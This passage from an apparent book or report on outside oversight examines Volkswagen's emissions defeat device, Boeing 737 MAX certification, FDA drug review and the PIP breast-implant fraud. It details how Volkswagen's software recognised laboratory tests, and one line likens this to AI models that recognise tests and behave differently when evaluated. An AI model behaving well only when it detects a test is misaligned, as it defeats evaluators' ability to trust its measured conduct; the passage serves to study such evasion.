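In the federal test, the car's wheels turn on rollers while the car stays in place. A driver follows a set speed for each moment of a simulated 17.8-kilometre trip lasting about 31 minutes, while instruments measure the exhaust. Contag, Li and colleagues point out in *How They Did It* that the fixed, public procedure lets an independent party repeat the test fairly. The maker also knows in advance exactly what conditions the car will be tested under.

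In 2006, Volkswagen engineers were designing a diesel engine for the American market. Supervisors realised that they could not meet stricter limits on nitrogen oxides, a group of pollutants that contribute to smog, with a car that enough customers would want. Instead, they had software written to detect when a car was being tested for emissions. Some engineers objected, and a supervisor told them to continue and, in effect, not to get caught.

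Contag and colleagues worked out how the software operated from engine-control programs and technical documents, many of which car enthusiasts had traded online. In the versions they describe, it worked as follows:

1. When the engine started, the software checked the air pressure and the temperatures of the coolant, fuel and oil. If these were within broad limits, it assumed that a test might be under way and kept the car in its clean mode.

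2. As the car moved, the software compared the distance covered with the time elapsed. It held pairs of curves that marked the highest and lowest distance a car could have covered at each moment of a known test.

3. Once the car had strayed outside every pair of curves, the software ruled out a test and switched to road mode, in which the car emitted far more nitrogen oxides.

4. Later versions also checked the steering for some of the tests. Turning the wheel more than 20 degrees for about a second ruled those tests out, because nobody needs to steer a car on rollers.

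If the software treated a laboratory test as normal driving, it would expose the fraud, but if it treated normal driving as a test, the car would only run clean for longer than necessary. Running clean put stress on the exhaust system, however, and in 2012 parts began to fail in customers' cars. Engineers suspected that the cars were spending too long in test mode. They changed the software so that cars started in road mode and switched only when they detected a test, and they added the steering check to detect tests more reliably. Volkswagen then installed the new software in cars already on the road and told customers that the update was an improvement.

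A laboratory that repeated the official test perfectly would not have discovered Volkswagen's fraud, because the cars' software detected the test and reduced emissions while it ran. AI models that recognise tests pose the same problem.

### What the road test found

The researchers who exposed the gap were studying how well diesel emissions controls worked on American roads, not looking for fraud. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research organisation, commissioned the study from engineers at West Virginia University, who received about $69,000 for the work, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

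*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) describes the tests. The team rented two diesel cars and got a third from a private owner. They loaded portable instruments into each car and drove it on five routes, including motorways, city streets and a mountain road, in and around Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco. They also drove one car about 4,000 kilometres from Los Angeles to Seattle and back. Two of the cars then went through the official test on rollers at the California Air Resources Board's laboratory.

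| Car | Nitrogen oxides on the road, compared with the legal limit | Nitrogen oxides in the official laboratory test |
|---|---|---|
| A, 2.0-litre engine | 15 to 35 times | About half the limit |
| B, 2.0-litre engine | 5 to 20 times | Less than 40% of the limit |
| C, 3.0-litre engine | At or below the limit, except about 10 times on the mountain route | No laboratory test |

The report did not name the cars' makers. The university later identified cars A and B as Volkswagens in *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (WVU Today, 2015).

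High readings on the road can have innocent causes. Hills and heavy traffic make an engine work differently, and a faulty car or instrument could also produce them. The team had checked the cars for fault codes and found none, and they compared the portable instruments with the laboratory's. A cold engine usually pollutes more, but the road tests began with warm engines. Car C, another diesel, met the limit on most of the same routes. Thompson and colleagues still could not say what caused the large discrepancy they had found. They had tested only three cars and warned against generalising from them.

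### From the finding to the admission

Volkswagen employees learned of the results in about March 2014, and the university finished its report in May. CARB, working with the EPA, ran more tests and asked Volkswagen increasingly detailed questions. Volkswagen supervisors decided to appear cooperative while hiding the software. In October 2014 employees blamed the results on driving patterns and technical issues, and in the following months the company offered repairs that did not address the real cause.

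The regulators then used their power to withhold approval from new cars. In January 2015, CARB refused to approve the 2016 models with 3.0-litre engines until Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, confirmed that these cars did not have the same problem. Audi falsely said so in a presentation, and CARB approved the cars the next day. The regulators also threatened to withhold approval for Volkswagen's other 2016 diesels. On 19 August, an employee ignored a script that supervisors had approved and told CARB that some cars treated their emissions differently on rollers and on the road. Volkswagen formally admitted to the defeat device on 3 September, about a year and a half after it had learned of the study. Audi did not admit to one in the 3.0-litre cars until November.

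Volkswagen pleaded guilty and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in penalties in a case involving about 590,000 cars sold in the United States, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. Scientific American reported that the company also admitted that 11 million of its diesels worldwide had the software used to cheat on emissions tests. The plea agreement required an outside monitor for three years. Volkswagen would propose three candidates, the Justice Department would choose one, and the company could not employ the monitor for at least two years afterwards.

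### Why renting the cars mattered

The West Virginia team knew less about the engines than Volkswagen did and had no right to see the company's software or records. But anyone could rent the cars, so Volkswagen could not refuse access, choose which cars were tested or insist on the official test procedure. The team's funding came from an organisation that did not sell cars, and Volkswagen had no say over publication.

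The team found the problem because they also drove the cars on the road as an owner would, in conditions the software had not been written to recognise as a test. Access to the cars was not enough by itself, since the same two cars passed on the rollers in CARB's laboratory. American rules at the time required road tests for heavy-duty engines but not for passenger cars. Volkswagen's first cheating diesels went on sale as 2009 models, so the fraud lasted for years even though a test costing less than $100,000 could reveal it.

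The outsiders also could not force an explanation. In a slide, West Virginia University (2019) credits ICCT with initiating the work, itself with investigating, and CARB with having "carried the torch". CARB could keep cars off the market until it got an answer, but getting one still took more than a year. Audi's false assurance shows how much a regulator can lose by trusting the maker's word again after an outside test has raised doubts.

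Reading the software might have exposed the fraud sooner, but it would have been hard before anyone knew what to look for. Contag and colleagues built a tool to search for the known Volkswagen device, and it flagged 406 of 926 versions of engine software. They also found a different, timer-based device in the Fiat 500X. Investigators can use road tests to detect that a car behaves differently outside the laboratory and read the code to find out why.

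### Europe's approval system and the move to road tests

European carmakers had more control over who approved their cars. They could get a model approved by the approval authority of any EU country and then sell it throughout the EU. They could also choose and pay the technical service, the organisation that carried out or witnessed the tests for the authority. A strict authority or technical service therefore risked losing business to a more lenient one. The car inspectors in Chile, whose pass rates rose when a competitor arrived, faced a similar risk.

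Europe also had early warnings. Thompson and colleagues cite earlier work by the European Commission's own research centre, which found that diesel cars on the road emitted on average four to seven times the limit for nitrogen oxides. The Commission set up a working group to design better tests. By 2014, organisations involved in that group had their own road measurements, which they supplied for an ICCT (2014) study of 15 diesel cars and 97 trips. The European findings mainly led to work on a future test, whereas an American regulator took similar findings to one maker and demanded an explanation.

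After the American case, the British, German and French governments tested almost 150 diesel models on the road. About 90% exceeded the limit they had met in the laboratory, and average emissions were more than six times the limit, according to an article from the University of Michigan. Most of the manufacturers did not face penalties like Volkswagen's, partly because they argued that the law allowed them to reduce emissions controls to protect the engine. The results show that the laboratory test predicted pollution poorly across the whole diesel fleet, but high road emissions alone do not prove fraud, and some of the manufacturers may have broken no law.

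Since September 2017, new models in the EU have had to pass a road test with portable instruments as well as a laboratory test. Traffic and weather vary, so software can't simply match the trip to a stored speed pattern. That variation also makes the results harder to compare. The first version of the rule allowed cars to emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides in the road test.

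Regulation (EU) 2018/858, which has applied since September 2020, added checks after approval. National authorities must test a minimum number of cars already on the market, and the European Commission can run its own tests and fine a carmaker up to €30,000 per car. Carmakers can still choose which authority approves a model, but a lenient approval helps them less if another body may test that model later.

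Outside groups can also test vehicles for suspicious emissions controls. ICCT's *Catching defeat devices* describes a seven-step method for doing this and demonstrates it on two Mercedes-Benz C-Class cars. But if the maker says the controls were needed to protect the engine, a regulator may still need the maker's design records to judge whether that is true.

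## The Boeing 737 MAX and certification work delegated to the maker

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approves aircraft, can ask for a maker's design records before a model carries passengers, whereas American regulators had to press Volkswagen for more than a year to learn what its engine software did. But the FAA leaves much of the checking to the maker's own employees, a practice known as delegation. It approved the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017, and within about two years two of the aircraft had crashed, killing 346 people. Boeing employees who acted for the FAA had known of weaknesses in the software involved in the crashes and had not told the agency.

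The most detailed account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation that drew on about 600,000 pages of records. They harshly criticize Boeing and the FAA, but nonpartisan technical reviewers agree with them on the main facts.

### How the FAA certifies aircraft and why it delegates

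A company that wants to sell a new aircraft model needs a type certificate, which approves the design. The company must show that the design meets each rule, and the FAA must confirm that it does. Each aircraft built to that design then needs its own airworthiness certificate. For the MAX, Boeing only had to amend an existing type certificate, because the model was the 12th variation on a design from 1967.

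The FAA has delegated some certification work for more than 50 years. It used to appoint individual engineers, who dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. In 2005 it created Organization Designation Authorization, under which it authorises a company. An experienced company can pick the employees who act for the FAA. Boeing had about 1,500 such employees. It paid and supervised them, and its managers and advisers handled most of their communication with the agency.

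Delegation lets the FAA use engineers who already know the product. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had about 45 staff, including 24 engineers, to cover all of Boeing's airliners. Without delegation, the agency would have to hire many more specialists or take much longer to certify each model. Regulators in other countries delegate for similar reasons. In 2018, four American makers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft. The FAA was supposed to keep the new and safety-critical parts of a design for itself and delegate the routine ones.

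Flying became much safer while delegation grew. By the FAA's figures, deaths per 100 million passengers in American commercial aviation fell by 95% in the 20 years to 2018. From 2010 to 2018, American airlines had one passenger death in about 90 million flights. This record makes it hard to argue that makers' employees routinely approve dangerous designs. But it also depends on pilots, maintenance and air traffic control, and it covers only American airlines, so it excludes both MAX crashes even though the FAA had approved the aircraft.

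### How MCAS became more powerful

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing mounted them further forward and higher to keep them clear of the ground. This changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that angle becomes too large, the wings lose lift and the aircraft stalls. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor measured a high angle, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, an adjustable surface at the tail, to push the nose down.

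Boeing had already used a version of MCAS on a military tanker. That version took readings from at least two sensors and moved the stabiliser only once per activation, and pilots could stop it by pulling back on the controls. The MAX also had two sensors, but its MCAS relied on one at a time and could activate repeatedly.

Boeing originally designed MCAS to work only at high speed, in conditions that airline pilots rarely meet, and to move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. Test pilots then found that the MAX handled poorly near a stall at low speed. In March 2016, a year before certification, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. According to the House committee, Boeing did not then analyse what would happen if one or more parts of the redesigned system failed. The project's chief engineer, who approved the change, later said he had not known that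 MCAS used a single sensor or could activate repeatedly.

Boeing relied on pilots to correct a false activation, and the FAA assumes in its guidance that they will respond within four seconds. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and found the result "catastrophic". The session showed that a trained pilot could respond too late to save the aircraft, but not that most pilots would, since Boeing's documents describe four seconds as typical and ten as slow.

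### What Boeing told the FAA

The committee's evidence shows how little of this reached the regulator.

| Date | Inside Boeing | At the FAA |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | A test pilot takes more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation | Boeing has no record of sharing the result |
| June 2013 | Employees plan to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an older system, and a delegated employee agrees | The committee found no evidence that the delegated employee reported the plan |
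| March 2016 | Managers approve the more powerful MCAS | An official agrees the same day to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, unaware of the change |
| June 2016 | A delegated employee raises concerns about repeated activation and faulty sensor readings | The employee does not pass the concerns on |

According to the minutes of the 2013 meeting, the reason for the plan was that "there may be a greater certification and training impact" if Boeing emphasised that MCAS was new. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving to the MAX. Southwest had ordered 200 aircraft and had options on 191 more, so the requirement could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million.

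Boeing denies that it hid MCAS. It told the committee that its employees had repeatedly mentioned MCAS to the FAA and described it as new, that they had reported that it had been extended to low speeds, and that FAA staff had seen it operate in test flights. The committee accepts that the FAA knew MCAS existed. The dispute is over whether the agency had enough information to recognise the danger.

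The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a panel from the FAA, NASA and foreign aviation authorities, found that separate groups within the FAA had received information about MCAS in fragments, and that some certification documents did not describe the low-speed version. It concluded that FAA engineers would probably have demanded a separate study if they had been given full details. That study would probably have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the part of the tail that pilots use to raise the nose.

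The FAA originally kept the right to approve two safety assessments that covered MCAS. In December 2016 it delegated approval of one to Boeing. In January 2017 it rejected the other, which needed corrections, but let Boeing approve the corrected version. Across the whole project, the FAA had delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks (32%) in 2013 and 79 of 91 (87%) by November 2016.

None of this clearly broke the certification rules. After the first crash, an FAA draft review found gaps in what Boeing had provided but did not find that Boeing had failed to comply. The Department of Transportation's inspector general, in *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes* (2021), likewise concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. But the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

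### The two crashes

On 28 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. An extra pilot in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew to cut electrical power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely. The captain's log entry did not mention this. The next day a different crew, whose manual did not describe MCAS, took off in the same aircraft. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

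The FAA issued an emergency directive on 7 November that did not mention MCAS. Boeing described the system to airlines three days later, and the MAX kept flying. On 10 March 2019, another false reading triggered MCAS four times on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, and all 157 people on board died. China, the European Union and Canada grounded the MAX before the FAA did so on 13 March.

The tests and analyses used to certify the 737 MAX did not adequately cover repeated activation of MCAS after a false reading from one sensor. Unlike Volkswagen's cars, whose software detected when they were being tested, the aircraft behaved the same way in tests as in normal use.

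### Pressure on delegated staff and on the regulator

In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the delegated employees who responded perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey does not show how often pressure led anyone to approve something unsafe. But it dates from the busiest period of the MAX's certification, and two senior managers on the project knew of the results and dismissed the problem. The Joint Authorities Technical Review also found signs of undue pressure, and found that Boeing's procedures discouraged delegated employees from raising concerns freely with the FAA.

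Some delegated employees did not tell the FAA about clear-cut problems. In 2017 Boeing discovered that an alert for disagreement between the two sensors, which was part of the approved design, did not work on more than 80% of MAX aircraft. A delegated employee agreed to put off the repair until 2020 and did not inform the FAA.

FAA employees reported pressure too. In a survey of the agency's safety staff that ended in February 2020, 56% of respondents in the certification service thought that outside pressure interfered with safety decisions. Only a quarter of the safety staff replied, and unhappy employees may have been more likely to reply. But the House committee gives specific cases, including one in which FAA managers overruled their own engineers on lightning protection for Boeing's 787.

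### The 2020 law and the return of Boeing's powers

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The act requires makers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including information about systems that can move the aircraft's controls without a command from the pilot. It restricts the delegation of certification work on critical design features until the FAA has checked the assumptions behind them, such as how quickly pilots will react. The FAA must also approve the employees whom makers choose for delegated work, and company supervisors may not interfere with them.

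The FAA withdrew Boeing's authority to issue airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. An airworthiness certificate confirms that a particular aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to fly. FAA inspectors then took over this last check before delivery, but the check could not correct a dangerous design that the agency had already approved.

The FAA did not catch every manufacturing fault. In January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight because Boeing's workers had not refitted four bolts. The FAA itself was issuing the certificates for new MAX aircraft when Boeing delivered that plane. A later inspector general's audit found weaknesses in how the FAA identified and resolved problems in 737 and 787 production, according to the Office of Senator Tammy Duckworth's *Duckworth Reacts to New Federal Report Detailing FAA's Boeing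 Oversight Failures*.

In September 2025, the FAA let Boeing issue airworthiness certificates again, but only in alternate weeks. Walsh (2026) reported in *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications* that the agency restored Boeing's full authority in July 2026 after an eight-month safety review. Boeing could then certify all its new MAX and 787 aircraft, according to Scripps News' *FAA will allow Boeing to resume certifying planes after years of safety* (2026).

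The FAA approved the MAX 10, a new and larger design, in October 2026 after thousands of hours of test flights, according to OPB's *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026). Ryan (2026) noted in *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* that the approval also triggered new safety requirements for the rest of the MAX fleet. Congress set these requirements in 2022, when it exempted the last MAX models from a rule on modern cockpit alerts. They include another source of angle-of-attack data, so that the aircraft depends less on any one sensor.

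### Did delegation fail, or disclosure and supervision?

Critics of delegation can point to the delegated employees' silence. Boeing paid them and controlled their careers, so they depended on the company even more than Gujarat's auditors depended on the plants that hired them. In February 2017, a month before the MAX was certified, FAA unions warned that a company with a large financial stake would not always judge its own compliance correctly. They also thought audits after certification were unlikely to find what the company had missed.

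But Boeing's employees did find important weaknesses. In 2015, one delegated employee asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. That was the right question, and an outsider might not have known enough to ask it. Boeing resembled the maker in the earlier calculation that catches most flaws but discloses few. No rule required Boeing to share the simulator result, and the delegated employees had no easy way to take their doubts to the FAA.

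Ending delegation would not have been enough either. FAA engineers working from the same incomplete documents could have made the same mistake, and if they had caught it, their managers could have overruled them. The Senate Commerce Committee's staff found that Boeing improperly influenced even the FAA's own simulator tests of pilots' reactions to an MCAS failure while the agency was deciding whether to let the MAX fly again.

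The evidence therefore fits a failure of disclosure and supervision better than a failure of delegation itself, but the two are hard to separate because delegating so much weakened supervision. The Joint Authorities Technical Review suggested that FAA engineers may have lacked the technical insight to judge the MAX because they had been so little involved. A regulator needs to do enough of the work to recognise when the maker's account is incomplete. The 2020 law addresses many of these problems, but the inspector general wrote in 2021 that it was "not clear" whether the FAA's oversight could identify future high-risk concerns at Boeing.

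### How the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) leads the investigation when an aircraft crashes in the United States. The FAA does not, because its own decisions may have contributed to the crash. People who call for independent investigations of AI incidents usually use the NTSB as their model. Congress separated the board from the Department of Transportation, the FAA's parent, in the Independent Safety Board Act of 1974. The president nominates its five members and the Senate confirms them. The board does not certify aircraft, write safety rules or fine companies, so it has no earlier approval of its own to defend.

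The NTSB is free to blame the regulator, the FAA. After a battery fire aboard a Boeing 787 in Boston in 2013, it criticised the FAA for failing to identify the design fault during certification. The board can also inspect wreckage and records and issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to testify or hand over material, and it can ask a court to enforce them. But a subpoena cannot produce a record that nobody made. In the Alaska Airlines case, Boeing told investigators that it could find no record of the work in which its staff had removed the panel.

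The board has only a few hundred employees and cannot keep experts on every aircraft and engine. Under its party system, it invites organisations with relevant technical knowledge, such as the maker, the airline and the pilots' union, to join the investigation. The FAA takes part by law. Specialists from these parties work in groups led by NTSB staff. Parties may not send lawyers or insurers. The parties can check the facts and submit their own proposed conclusions, but the board's staff write the analysis and its members vote on the probable cause.

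Like delegation, the party system uses the maker's knowledge, but the NTSB keeps control of the inquiry and publication. Parties may not release investigative information without the board's approval. In June 2024, the board sanctioned Boeing for discussing the Alaska Airlines investigation with reporters, and cut off the company's access to the information investigators were gathering. Critics object that companies facing lawsuits still get early access to evidence and can try to steer investigators towards other explanations. Competing parties provide some protection, since a pilots' union has good reason to challenge a maker that blames the pilots.

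The MAX crashes happened in Indonesia and Ethiopia, so those countries led the investigations. The NTSB took part because an American company had designed and built the aircraft. Its specialists helped trace how the FAA had delegated the MCAS safety assessments. In September 2019, before either country had published its final report, the NTSB also issued recommendations about the assumptions manufacturers use to predict how pilots will respond to several alerts at once.

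The NTSB cannot order anyone to follow its recommendations. The Department of Transportation must answer those addressed to it within 90 days and give reasons if it declines to follow them. The NTSB publishes each recommendation, tracks whether the response is acceptable, and closes the file when the recipient has acted or clearly will not. By the board's long-run count, recipients have acted acceptably on about four in five recommendations. This is a high rate for nonbinding advice, but a minor change to a manual counts the same as an expensive redesign, and some recipients take years to act.

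## How medicines and medical implants are checked before sale

Drug companies run the trials of their own medicines, much as Boeing did most of the certification work on the 737 MAX. But the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) receives the plan for a trial before it starts and the records of individual patients after it ends, so a company has less chance to leave out a bad result. In Europe, the maker of a medical implant needs a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that an EU member state has designated to assess products. The maker usually chooses and pays this body. One notified body, TÜV Rheinland, certified breast implants for years while their French maker filled most of them with unapproved silicone.

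### How the FDA checks a medicine

A new medicine usually goes through these steps:

1. Before testing the drug in people, the company sends the FDA its laboratory results and a trial plan. The plan names the primary outcome, which is the measurement that will decide whether the trial succeeded. The agency has 30 days to object.

2. The company pays for the trials and runs them, usually through hospitals and contractors. In most of the important ones, chance decides who gets the drug and who gets a placebo or another treatment.

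3. When it applies to sell the drug, the company submits the results of its trials, including the ones that failed, with data on each patient.

4. FDA statisticians and doctors reanalyse the data. They can check whether the result depends on which patients the company left out or how it treated missing measurements.

5. Inspectors visit some of the trial sites to compare the submitted data with patients' medical records. They may also inspect the factory.

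6. The agency approves the drug or refuses it, and the company cannot sell it without approval.

The FDA seldom tests drugs on patients itself. Its review is independent because rules determine what a company must hand over and the agency's own staff analyze the data. The company still chooses the dose, the patients and the length of the trial, and reanalyzing data from an eight-week trial can't reveal a side effect that appears after two years. But the agency can object to a weak design and refuse to approve the drug if the company ignores the objection.

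A drug company has to report a disappointing trial, and the FDA already has the trial plan, so it would notice if the results never arrived. Boeing, by contrast, had no duty to tell its regulator about the simulator session in which a pilot responded too slowly.

### Antidepressant trials in FDA files and in journals

The FDA's files also make it possible to measure what companies and researchers leave out when they don't have to report everything. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) compared the agency's reviews of 74 trials, which tested 12 antidepressants in 12,564 patients, to what medical journals published about them.

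| FDA's judgement of the trial | Number of trials | Published in line with the FDA's judgement | Published as though positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | Not applicable | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

Of the 51 published trials, 48 (94%) looked positive, but the FDA judged 51% of the full set to be positive. The published results also overstated how well the drugs worked. On average, patients on the drugs did better than patients on placebo by 0.31 standard deviations in the FDA's data and by 0.41 in the journals, a difference about a third larger. The drugs still beat placebo in the complete data, so selective publication made a modest benefit look bigger.

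The comparison cannot show who was responsible. Companies may not have submitted the negative trials, or journals may have rejected them.

Trial registration is meant to give outsiders some of the information the FDA has, by listing trials publicly before anyone knows the results. The American registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000, but few companies used it at first. In 2004 a group of leading medical journals announced that they would publish only trials registered in advance, and registrations rose by 73% within five months in 2005. A 2007 law made registration compulsory for many trials and called for a public database of basic results.

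Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison for 30 trials of four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013. The FDA had judged half of them positive, and journals reported all 15 of those accurately. Journals also reported 7 of the 15 negative trials (47%) accurately, compared with 11% of the older negative trials by a slightly revised count. They exaggerated the average benefit by 0.05 standard deviations, down from 0.10 for the older drugs. Registration probably helped, but lawsuits and bad publicity over antidepressants could also have changed companies' behaviour, and four drugs are a small sample. The law's threat was also weak, since the government had left uncollected more than $5 billion in accrued fines for unreported results.

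Two of the newer trials show why an advance plan and a reanalysis are useful. Both tested the antidepressant desvenlafaxine and failed on their primary outcome. The company's researchers published them together in one article, which reported a statistically significant benefit. They had combined the two trials and handled dropouts with a different method from the main one in the FDA's analysis. When Turner and colleagues combined the results using the original method, the benefit was small enough to be due to chance. The new method may have been reasonable, but researchers who can choose a method after seeing the data can pick one that gives a more favorable result.

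The FDA sometimes approves a drug despite knowing of failed trials. Journals published two trials of the antidepressant vilazodone, both positive, but the FDA also had the results of five negative ones. Three of the five tested only doses of 20 milligrams or less, half the dose in the successful trials, so they provide little evidence about the dose that worked. The FDA approved the drug in 2011, when it generally asked for two convincing trials. A doctor who relied on the journals would not have known about the five negative trials.

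### Do user fees make the FDA too lenient?

Since 1992, drug companies have paid the FDA to review their drugs. The fee for a new drug application with clinical data was about $4.7 million in fiscal year 2026, and fees cover roughly two-thirds of the agency's spending on human medicines. In return, the FDA agrees to deadlines, usually ten months for a standard review and six for a priority one.

Critics say these fees make the FDA depend on the companies it regulates, as pollution auditors in Gujarat depended on the companies they audited. However, a company owes the fee whether or not the FDA approves its drug. And unlike drivers in Chile, who could take their cars to another inspector, it cannot take its application to a more lenient American agency. The drug industry does have influence as a group, because Congress must renew the fees every five years and the FDA negotiates its goals with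 companies beforehand.

The fees paid for more reviewers, and reviews became faster. According to the US General Accounting Office's *Effect of User Fees on Drug Approval Times, Withdrawals, and Other Agency Activities* (2002), the median approval time for new drugs fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. For a seriously ill patient, a year's delay in a good drug can be as harmful as the approval of a bad one. In the same report, the share of new drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons rose only from 3.1% to 3.5%. Companies withdraw so few drugs that this difference could easily be due to chance.

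The FDA's review deadlines may have done more harm than its funding from drug companies. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons as drugs approved at other times. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3 to 27.8, and FDA staff disputed the data. If the effect is real, a taxpayer-funded agency with the same deadlines would have the same problem.

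### Accelerated approval and trials that come after the sale

In 1992 the FDA began to approve some drugs for serious diseases before it knew whether they helped patients live longer or feel better. Under accelerated approval, a company can rely on an indirect measure that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit, such as a shrinking tumour. It must then run another trial to confirm the benefit.

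This gave people with HIV earlier access to drugs that worked, and the leukaemia drug imatinib, which the FDA approved this way in 2001, proved very effective. But a company that is already selling its drug has less reason to hurry with a trial that might end the sales. *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) covers 46 uses of cancer drugs approved between 2013 and 2017. Confirmatory trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life for 43% of them. The FDA had converted 63% to regular approval, in some cases based on another indirect measure. The drugs without a confirmed benefit may still have helped patients, but doctors had prescribed them for more than five years without knowing whether they did.

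Removing a drug can also take years. The FDA approved Makena in 2011 to prevent premature births, and a larger trial found no benefit in 2019. The maker contested the agency's attempt to withdraw it, and the drug stayed on the market until April 2023. A law passed in December 2022 lets the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval, and speeds up withdrawal if the trial fails.

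### How Europe certified implants

Under a 1993 EU directive, no government agency had to approve an implant before sale. The maker could choose any notified body in the EU, and a certificate from that body allowed it to sell the implant throughout the European market. *Situation update on checking procedures performed by the health authorities* (2012), a report by the French health products agency (AFSSAPS) and the health ministry, explains that the directive limited public authorities to basic monitoring and that the system differed fundamentally from the one for medicines.

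For the riskiest devices, which have included breast implants since 2003, the notified body read the design file and audited the maker's quality system (its written procedures for making and checking the product). It then visited the factory about once a year.

| Question | New medicine at the FDA | High-risk implant under the 1993 directive |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose and paid the examiner? | The law gives the job to the FDA, and the company pays a fixed fee | The maker chose and paid a notified body |
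| What could the examiner see? | Trial plans, patient data, trial sites and the factory | The design file, the quality system and the factory, plus other records and tests if it asked for them |
| Could the maker prepare for the check? | It knows about many inspections in advance, but the FDA already has the trial plan | It usually knew the date of a visit |
| Who controlled publication? | The FDA publishes its reviews of approved drugs, and in 2025 it began to publish rejection letters | The audit report went to the maker, and the authorities did not automatically get a copy |
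| What followed from a bad result? | The company could not sell the drug | The notified body could refuse, suspend or withdraw the certificate |

The American rules for implants were stricter than Europe's in some respects but not all. The FDA never approved the silicone implants of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), the French company at the centre of the scandal. But PIP sold implants filled with salt water in the United States from 1996, when a maker needed to show only that such an implant was equivalent to one already on sale. Hundreds of American patients later sued because their implants had deflated.

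### The silicone that PIP hid

PIP told regulators that it filled its silicone implants with NuSil, an American gel suitable for medical use, but it filled most of them with its own gel, made partly from industrial silicone oils. *The great French breast implant scandal* (Sage, Huet and Rosnoblet, 2012) reports from police files that NuSil cost about €35 a litre and PIP's gel about €5. An average implant needed a third of a litre, so the company saved €9.90 on each one, and investigators estimated that it saved nearly €1.2 million in 2009. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, told police that about 75% of the implants contained the unapproved gel.

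Criminal investigators dated its use to October 2002, according to *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a judgment of the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court. Mas told police that the company had hidden the ingredients since 1997 or earlier.

TÜV Rheinland, a German company, approved PIP's quality system in 1997 and the design of its silicone implants in 2004, and later renewed both approvals. Its auditors gave about ten days' notice of a visit. PIP's staff used that time to clear away the cheap silicone and prepare documents that did not mention it.

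TÜV made eight announced visits between 1998 and 2008, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017*. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses PIP la Cour de cassation ordonne un nouveau procès* counts 13 checks between October 1997 and January 2010. None of them led TÜV to report a breach of the rules. TÜV audited PIP's procedures but did not have the contents of any implant analysed.

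Comparing PIP's recorded gel purchases with its implant production could have exposed the fraud without any laboratory work. PIP deleted its purchases of unapproved gel from its purchasing database but did not invent purchases of NuSil to replace them. Its records therefore showed no NuSil purchases in 2004, when it made about 20,000 silicone implants. At a third of a litre each, these needed roughly 6,600 litres of gel.

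TÜV argued in court that the comparison was harder than it looked, because PIP made several kinds of implant from many raw materials, including other NuSil products. An auditor would also have had to allow for gel left over from earlier years and for cancelled orders. These factors might explain a shortfall in a single year, but the court found that purchases had dropped sharply from 2002, and TÜV could have asked the only approved supplier how much it had delivered.

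### How the fraud came to light

French inspectors had visited PIP in June 2001 and found a significant number of faults, but they accepted the company's answers and did not return for almost nine years. According to AFSSAPS's official summary, *Situation update of the controls regarding the Poly Implant Prothèse company* (2012), the agency relied during that time on reports of faulty implants and on TÜV's audits, though it did not receive the audit reports.

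Those reports gave little warning. By the end of 2009, surgeons and other health professionals had reported ruptures in 0.11% of the PIP silicone implants sold in France, which was similar to the rate for several other brands. After the agency banned the implants, the reported rate rose to 0.94% by the end of 2011. Some implants broke in those two years, but many of the new reports concerned older ruptures that surgeons had not previously reported.

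With PIP's own reports included, the rate in 2009 was much higher, at 0.61%. AFSSAPS treated the increase as a sign that PIP reported more fully than its competitors, and left the company's figures out when it looked for trends. The agency had some reason to do this, because it had no equally complete figures for the other brands. But a maker has little reason to exaggerate its own failures, so the figures deserved an investigation.

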